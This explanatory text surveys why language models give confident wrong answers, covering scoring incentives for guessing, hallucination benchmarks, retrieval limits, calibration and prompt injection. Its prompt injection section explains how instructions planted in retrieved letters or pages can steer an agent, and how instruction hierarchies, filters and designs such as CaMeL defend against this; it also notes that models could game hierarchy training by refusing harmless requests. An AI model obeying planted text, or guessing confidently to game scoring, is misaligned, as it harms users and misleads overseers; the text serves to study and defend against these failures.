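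The theory fits some facts better than others. It correctly predicts that models rarely get capital cities wrong, because capitals come up constantly in training text. But books and articles also tend to come up repeatedly, on web pages and in reference lists, and invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases. The later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that neural networks may represent titles poorly. The bound also assumes that people ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text covers.

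### Tests that reward a guess

Models still guess even though later training can teach them to decline, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that on a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average and declining scores zero. It adds that some developers also use such tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains models to guess.

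Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
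|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Many school exams have used such penalties. The new step is to tell the model the stakes, so that it can guess freely in a quiz but be more cautious about a drug dose. This works only as well as the model can judge its chance of being right.

The best evidence for the argument is a comparison in the *Nature* paper of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

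| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The last row shows that GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly, but withheld some answers until it was given one more instruction.

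The researchers also tested a remedy on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and gave an answer only if it judged the two attempts consistent. For Grok 4, this lowered accuracy from 49% to 36% but raised the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer from 0.02 to 0.21. When the prompt stated the scoring, the remedy helped all four models under every rule, including plain accuracy. The plain accuracy comparison isn't quite like for like, because there the second step chose the better answer instead of declining. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even when the prompt stated the scoring, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

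### Objections to the incentive account

The comparison of scoring rules doesn't show how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but don't separate them experimentally. The 2026 paper compares questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest response differs.

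Training experiments suggest that incentives contribute to invented answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *I-CALM* (2026) aims for a similar effect through prompts, without retraining.

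Three of the 2025 paper's four authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and the paper places much of the responsibility on public leaderboards. But companies choose their own training rewards, and OpenAI was willing to release GPT-5-mini, a model with lower accuracy and far fewer errors. Leaderboards probably discourage that choice without preventing it.

The proposed scoring has practical limits too. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out useful ones such as "probably 1771, but check". A model could learn to follow stated penalties in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation.

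### Why the impossibility proofs say little about error rates

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses the theory of computation to prove that every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. The proof applies the diagonal argument described earlier, in which the true answer to each question is defined to differ from a listed model's answer.

A model can hallucinate on infinitely many inputs even if those inputs make up a negligible share of the ones that occur in use. Suppose a model answers every question of up to a million characters correctly and every longer one wrongly. It errs on infinitely many questions, yet a person who types questions by hand may never see a mistake. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves more generally that, with enough training data of good quality, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small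 as desired, even though the set of inputs that cause one remains infinite.

Kalai and colleagues' bound does give a rate, but only for a model that imitates its training text. The diagonal argument also counts a false answer and an admission of ignorance alike as errors, since both differ from the defined truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, distinguishes the two. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered, but hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

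### How often current models invent answers

In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

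The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. For Fable 5.2 this works out at roughly 57%, so when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined or gave a partial one. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest rate, 4%.

A low rate does not measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranked near the top with 8%, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Someone choosing a model for factual questions needs to know both the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones. Results also vary by subject.

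Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When it began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Later, on the same version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% of its answers correct, which implies that about 24% were wrong. Fable 5.2 halved the share of wrong answers on a harder version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed the questions most models could answer. The questions are deliberately difficult, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

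Benchmark scoring is changing as well. Artificial Analysis now gives no credit on its legal test for work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

### What search can and can't fix

In retrieval-augmented generation, a scaffold searches for documents and puts them in the prompt. This can supply rare facts and information about events after the training cutoff, and it also avoids the reversal problem.

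In a common version of retrieval, an embedding model converts each document into one vector in advance. It then converts the question into a vector, and the software returns the *k* documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the question's. The language model receives only those documents, so if the right one isn't among them, it has to answer from its weights or decline to answer.

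*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of entries in the vectors limits which sets of documents a search can return. With one entry per vector, each document is a single number, and a query can only rank the documents in ascending or descending order. Out of four documents, it can return the two largest or the two smallest, but none of the other four pairs. More entries make more sets possible, but, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) states, for any fixed number of entries there are sets that no query can return.

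Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a dataset of very simple questions, such as who likes a certain thing, each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models failed on it. The theorem is probably not the direct cause, because in exact arithmetic, vectors with four entries are enough to return any pair from a collection of any size. If document number *t* has the vector $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$, a query made from the coefficients of $-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$ ranks documents *a* and *b* above all the others. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but their precision is limited, and training has to place documents by meaning, without a list of the pairs people will ask for. The failure on pairs looks more like a limit on what training can learn, while the theorem applies to larger sets.

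This matters most for questions that combine conditions in unusual ways, such as a request for all contracts with both a certain supplier and a certain penalty clause. Keyword search often handles these well because it can match any combination of words. A system can also store several vectors per document, or have the language model read a longer list of candidates and choose. A model that can search repeatedly can try each condition separately and compare the results.

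Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can search, a test with no penalty for errors still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful, and that search may not help with miscalculations. Retrieved pages can also be out of date or wrong. If two pages give different birth dates for Nicolas Chopin, the model still has to choose one or report both.

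## Instructions and data in the same input

A document a model retrieves may contain a sentence that reads like an instruction, and the model may follow it. Suppose a tenant in Geneva tells an assistant, in English, to open and summarize a letter from the landlord. The letter ends with "Please reply in French." The landlord meant this for tenants who write back, so the summary should still be in English. But if the tenant had asked for a draft reply to the landlord, the assistant should have followed the request and written it in French.

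### Why the model has no separate channel for commands

Before the model runs, the scaffold joins the operator's instructions, the tenant's request and the letter into one sequence of tokens. It usually adds special tokens to show where each part begins. The word "reply" gets the same embedding in the letter as it would in the operator's instructions, and attention then mixes information from all the parts. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, show this by splitting the attention sum in two:

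$$\mathbf{y}_i = W^{O}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{ij}W^{V}\mathbf{x}_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{ij}W^{V}\mathbf{x}_j\Bigr)$$

Here $T$ contains the positions of trusted text and $U$ those of untrusted text, such as the letter. Both sums use the same weights, and softmax gives every visible position a positive share, so the letter contributes to the vectors from which the model computes its next word or action. Training can teach the model to treat text differently after a special token, but this behavior depends on the learned weights, whereas the mask that hides later positions works whatever the weights are.

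Databases can keep commands and content separate by design, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. In a parameterized query, a library's catalog program sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find books with the title ___", and sends the reader's search term separately. If the reader types "Delete All Records", the database searches for a book with that title. It can't treat the words as a command, because only the program's text can define the command.

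A language model has no equivalent of the blank, and adding one would remove much of what makes the model useful. Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares language models with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same lines as conversations. Telephone companies could separate the two, but people want a language model to change what it does in response to what it reads, as the tenant does when asking for a draft answer.

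Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody exploits the missing boundary by putting instructions into text that a model will read. Pant and colleagues argue that no training can prevent it completely. Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could tell, from a vector alone, whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

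$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\text{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of vector have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time. The embeddings overlap because instructions and documents share many words, but the researchers only assume that the vectors in later layers overlap too. A transformer could in principle use the special tokens to label every vector with its source, and then the two kinds would not overlap.

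Their stronger argument is that training covers a finite number of texts, so it can't guarantee how the model will treat all the others. The missing boundary between instructions and data therefore looks more like a learnability limit than an expressivity limit.

### Training an order of priority

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the sources of text. OpenAI now puts system messages (from the model's provider) first, then developer messages (from whoever built the application), user messages and tool messages. The landlord's letter arrives in a tool message. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the order precisely. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible answers and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions of source number $i$, counting from the top. Then

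$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some answer is in both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the developer requires English and the tenant asks for three sentences, only three-sentence English answers remain. None of them could satisfy "Please reply in French", so the model should ignore that sentence. But if nobody had specified a language, three-sentence French answers would still be allowed, and a model following the rule literally would switch to French. The order resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't determine whether a sentence was an instruction to the model in the first place.

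Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini on simple tasks, such as including a certain word in every answer. A second model wrote lower-priority messages to make GPT-5 mini fail, and a short program checked the answers. A model could do well on many such tasks by refusing, for example whenever the input contains a password, so the researchers included harmless requests for which a refusal counted as a failure.

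| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to the higher-priority instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| The same, against people who adapted their attempts | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83% | 83% |
| Win rate in chat against o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show a modest loss of usefulness. The second row matters more for security, because human testers' attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time.

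Developers can also intervene while the model is running. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited the values stored in the key-value cache, strengthening those from higher-priority text and weakening those from conflicting text. When instructions directly conflicted in tests, this raised accuracy on the higher-priority instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%, with hardly any loss of speed.

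### Marking and filtering the text

A few ranks are often too coarse for an agent that reads from many sources. They also don't help if the tenant pastes the letter into the request, because both then have the user message's rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes labelling any stretch of text with a numbered privilege level, with lower numbers taking precedence. But the labels are also tokens, so the model still has to learn to follow them.

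*ASIDE* (2025) marks data inside the model by rotating the embedding of every token that the software has classified as data. A quarter turn, for example, changes the vector (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The word "Reply" then has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. An earlier design added a learned vector to the data embeddings. No wording in the data can change either kind of mark, which is an advantage over labels in the text. But the rotated vectors still pass through the same attention layers as the instructions, and only training determines what the model does with them.

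Filters are meant to catch suspicious text before the model reads it. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. To catch these attacks, a filter has to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

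Asking the user to confirm each sensitive action is another common safeguard. It works in theory, but tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

These measures can be very effective together. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. Attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone. When a layer that scans incoming text and a layer that blocks dangerous actions were also active, attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

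Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence that the attack success rate is low, but not that it is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Attackers also don't choose at random, and they can keep trying and reuse whatever works. As with errors over long tasks, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. Many published defences have failed under determined testing. A failure rate that would be excellent for ordinary mistakes may therefore be inadequate against attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described a 1% attack success rate as still a "meaningful risk".

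### Designs that keep untrusted text away from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the assumption that somebody will eventually fool the model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What outside text can still affect |
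|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything | The content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the text | The values that the second model extracts |
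| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which calls tools and text-reading models | The values in the program |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Depends on the rest of the system |

(The last design guards mainly against the user. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, could turn a customer's message into a database search and then write its offer without seeing the message again.)

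Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, each file goes to a separate model call that can only answer whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a misleading file is included in the email, which its author could also have achieved by writing an actual invoice.

In the plan-then-execute design, an agent chooses its actions before carrying any of them out. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email one fixed address. A calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

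CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by controlling where data may go. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Where the program needs information from a document, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, stores each extracted value with two labels. One records where the value came from and the other who may read it.
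4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the system's rules.

The planning model can refer to an extracted value by name but never reads it. If the tenant asks the agent to send the signed lease to the address in the landlord's letter, the plan is legitimate, but the address comes from the letter. The labels let the interpreter check whether that recipient may read the lease, and refuse to send it if not. An ordinary sandbox would not catch a wrong recipient, because it only limits which programs and connections the agent can use. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, a sandbox that permits email will also permit an email with the wrong contents.

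The guarantee covers only the system's actions, so the second model may still extract the wrong date or write a misleading summary. Pant and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to CaMeL, because software outside the transformer authorizes the actions.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, with "comparable task performance". But such designs exclude some kinds of task. For example, an agent asked to "read the landlord's letter and do whatever it requires" can't plan its actions before it reads the letter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) eases this restriction for agents that operate a computer by having the planner write branches in advance, such as what to do if a certain button is missing, but this works only for situations the planner can foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose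 agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model.

### Whether the problem can be removed

David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He called language models "inherently confusable" and advised against using one where the remaining risk is intolerable. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

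Official advice in 2026 has remained consistent with this view. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand wrote in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that controls on input can "partially mitigate" common risks. They recommended agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In June, Ariel Fogel of the software-security organization OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In August, the NCSC's interim advice was not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework (reported in Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

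The Opus 5 results show attacks succeeding less often, but these assessments concern guarantees, so the two don't conflict. The success rate may fall much further, and OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person does. Even then, a company that needs certainty about a particular action would have to get it from the software around the model, as it does with its human staff.

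### Permissions that depend on who wrote the text

A system's permissions should therefore depend on who can write the text it reads. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A landlord can write to a tenant but can't open the tenant's bank account, so an assistant that has just read the landlord's letter shouldn't be able to open the account either.

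In OpenAI's version, an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and an action worth triggering. An assistant that reads strangers' emails can be influenced, but if it can only display a summary, the attacker has no action worth triggering. If an assistant can make payments but reads only its owner's typed requests, an attacker has little way to influence it. When a job requires both outside input and the power to take such actions, ordinary software can limit the damage, for example by capping the refunds an AI customer-service agent can give, as companies already do for human employees.

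Before deciding whether to deploy a system, the person setting its permissions has to trace where its input comes from, including the less obvious sources. A shared calendar contains text from anyone who can send an invitation. An agent's notes may contain sentences from pages it read last week, and a compacted history may preserve an outsider's request without recording who made it. A summary of a landlord's letter should therefore carry the same restrictions as the letter.

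## Why fluent answers hide errors

Restricting an assistant's permissions limits the damage it can do. But a tenant who asks it to summarize a landlord's letter still has to decide whether the summary is right, and a summary with the wrong date reads just as well as a correct one.

A model can learn the pattern of a sentence such as "Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771" without retaining the date, because the pattern appears far more often in training text than the date does. It writes in much the same style whether the date comes from its weights, a retrieved page or a guess, and the sentence reads just as smoothly if 1771 is changed to 1770. People who don't know something often hesitate or become vague, so readers are used to treating smooth, specific prose as a sign of knowledge.

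Later training can strengthen a model's tendency to give fluent answers whether or not they are correct. People who score a model's answers can tell at a glance whether an answer is clear and well organized, but they have to look up facts, such as dates, to know whether it is right. Raters who don't check will reward well-written answers even when they are wrong.

### When the right answer looks unlikely

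Sometimes fluency causes the error. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, argues that training a model to predict the next word should make it more accurate when the correct output is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. For example, the procedure for reversing a list of words is the same for any list, but models did better when the reversed list formed a likely sequence.

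Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the letters favour the correct word, which is rare, over a common word by 20 to 1. If the common word is 100 times as frequent in that kind of sentence, a model that combines both factors will favour it by 5 to 1, and the wrong output will read more naturally than the right one.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1. One was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model's accuracy was 92% when the decoded message was highly probable text and 47% when it was highly improbable. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers.

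Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of common tasks, but o1 closed most of this gap. It was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens for second letters. The gap came back on harder versions of these tasks. For example, when all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

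These figures are out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on maths and symbols, a category that includes reversing and editing strings, which leaves little room for an effect of that size when a current model reasons at length. But familiar patterns still influence newer models in other tasks. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested models that transcribe images of documents and found that they tend to correct words that look wrong. Scrambled words added 2.04 percentage points to the word error rate of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. An instruction to copy everything exactly reduced this to 1.07 points but raised the error rate on unaltered documents from 0.29% to 0.66%. The instruction is therefore useful for a document that is likely to contain odd spellings, but may add errors to a clean one.

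*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models genuine riddles and questions that sound like riddles but have literal answers. One such question might be "What has two hands and can clap?" The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles but 50.7% on the imitations, because they looked for inventive answers where none was needed. Memorization explains part of the high score on genuine riddles. Given the first 40% of each riddle, one model could complete 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that had memorized more riddles also solved more.

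People, like models, find familiar answers easier. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested both on Dutch word puzzles and found that accuracy was associated with how common the answer was, at 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. But a person who is stuck may leave the line blank, as the best human solver did, while a weak model in the same test wrote down part of the clue or a word that fitted only one clue.

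### Calibration and discrimination

A reader who can't see an error in the prose needs another way to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. How useful that estimate is depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

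Suppose a model answers five questions. Its confidence is 90%, 80% and 60% on the three it gets right, and 70% and 50% on the two it gets wrong. Its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. To measure discrimination, we compare each right answer with each wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs (all but 60% against 70%), so the score, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning confidence at random gives an average AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

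Subtracting 10 points from every confidence score would make the average match the accuracy but leave the AUC at 0.83, because the order would stay the same. A model that always reported 60% confidence would also match its accuracy, but its AUC would be 0.5 (counting ties as half), and its scores would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Anyone with a record of past answers can fix calibration by adjusting the scores, but discrimination is much harder to fix because that requires new information about each answer.

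An average can hide errors that cancel out, so with more data researchers sort the answers into $M$ groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in group $m$, and $\text{conf}$ and $\text{acc}$ are the group's average confidence and accuracy. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 50% accuracy, the error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10, or 15 percentage points.

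### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. They calculated that confidence from the model's token probabilities, which users don't normally see. The 301 participants each judged 40 answers. They saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

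| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

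In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had nine words and gave no reasons. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, with moderate statistical evidence of no difference.

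Readers did respond to wording such as "I am not sure". The researchers simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the judgments for which the two agreed. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew enough to find a better answer than the model's. They adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A user who can look things up would gain more, because the wording would show which answers to check.

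These are old models, and most participants were judging subjects they didn't know. An expert would probably notice more errors. But people often ask models about subjects they don't know, so the experiment resembles a common situation.

People also judge a model by what they have already seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people change their expectations about other questions after seeing a model get something right or wrong. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. A person who can solve a very hard Sudoku can surely write a row of 30 characters, but current models that solve such Sudokus sometimes fail a maze because they write a row of 29.

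"Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect? Measuring the Human Generalization Function" reports that when the stakes are high, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to use them for. Suppose people leave a model's answers unchecked only on questions where they feel almost certain it will be right. They trust a weaker model on 100 questions, and it gets 98 right. They trust a stronger model on 1,000 questions, and it gets 930 right. The stronger model is more useful overall, but 7% of its unchecked answers are wrong, compared with 2% of the weaker model's.

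### Errors in answers about the news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC articles in six languages, typically within a day of publication. Average accuracy was 88.1%, and the best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. The best systems scored about 60% on a similar test in 2022. But the multiple-choice format helped. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, as they do in ordinary use.

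In over 70% of the 1,497 errors, the search found nothing relevant or found a different source on the same subject. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, English maritime sources put it at 10% to 12%, and a model answered from the English sources. Even a reader who follows the link will find such an answer confirmed, because it matches the page it came from. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, about 10 points below every other language in the test.

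How often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a weak relationship between citation rate and accuracy.

When the researchers slightly altered a fact in the question, as a user might by misremembering, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on the unaltered questions scored 19% to 70%. The most vulnerable one accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Someone who is mistaken about a story is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer and less likely to notice it.

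Journalists who judged whole answers found more to criticize. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports on more than 3,000 responses from four assistants, assessed by journalists from 22 public broadcasters in a project led by the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The 45% includes faults that a test of single facts does not measure, such as missing or misleading attributions, which were a serious problem in 31% of answers. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they are pressing regulators to act on how assistants handle news.

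For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A missing qualification is especially hard to notice because the answer is shorter and clearer without it.

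The risk also depends on what people would use instead. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

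### How well models predict their own success

One possible remedy is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except that Claude models improved as they became more capable.

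In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming jobs in a row. The model could decline any job, and it gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Each model could do half of the jobs, so it would earn nothing on average by accepting them all, and 50 cents per job offered by accepting only those it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. It had not become better at predicting which jobs it could do, but being more selective let it use the ability it already had. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

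The researchers also asked the models to estimate their chance of success after every step of longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after they finished than at the start, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest model tested was GPT-5.1, so the tests need repeating on current agents.

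Other studies suggest that models judge whether they can do a task by how familiar it looks. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) asked models whether they could do certain tasks, then altered the tasks slightly and asked again. Every model changed its judgment in more than 45% of cases, though some of these changes may have been justified, because a small alteration can make a task much harder. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all wrote factual questions they could clearly answer. One likely reason is that people wrote most of a model's pretraining text before the model existed, so the text describes people and earlier models.

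Training on human preferences can make a model's probabilities less informative. Suppose that, in some context, one continuation is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and that the model gives the first a probability of $q$. In pretraining, its average score is

$$0.6\ln q+0.4\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q=0.6$, so pretraining rewards an accurate probability. In reinforcement learning, a model that earns one point for each preferred answer scores on average

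$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)$$

which keeps rising until $q=1$. The best strategy is to give the first answer every time, and the probability then no longer shows any doubt. Real training usually stops short of this extreme, but it helps explain why GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. The same would happen if a program awarded the points. Human raters may add a bias of their own, because if they react to long explanations as the participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues did, longer answers will earn higher scores without being more accurate.

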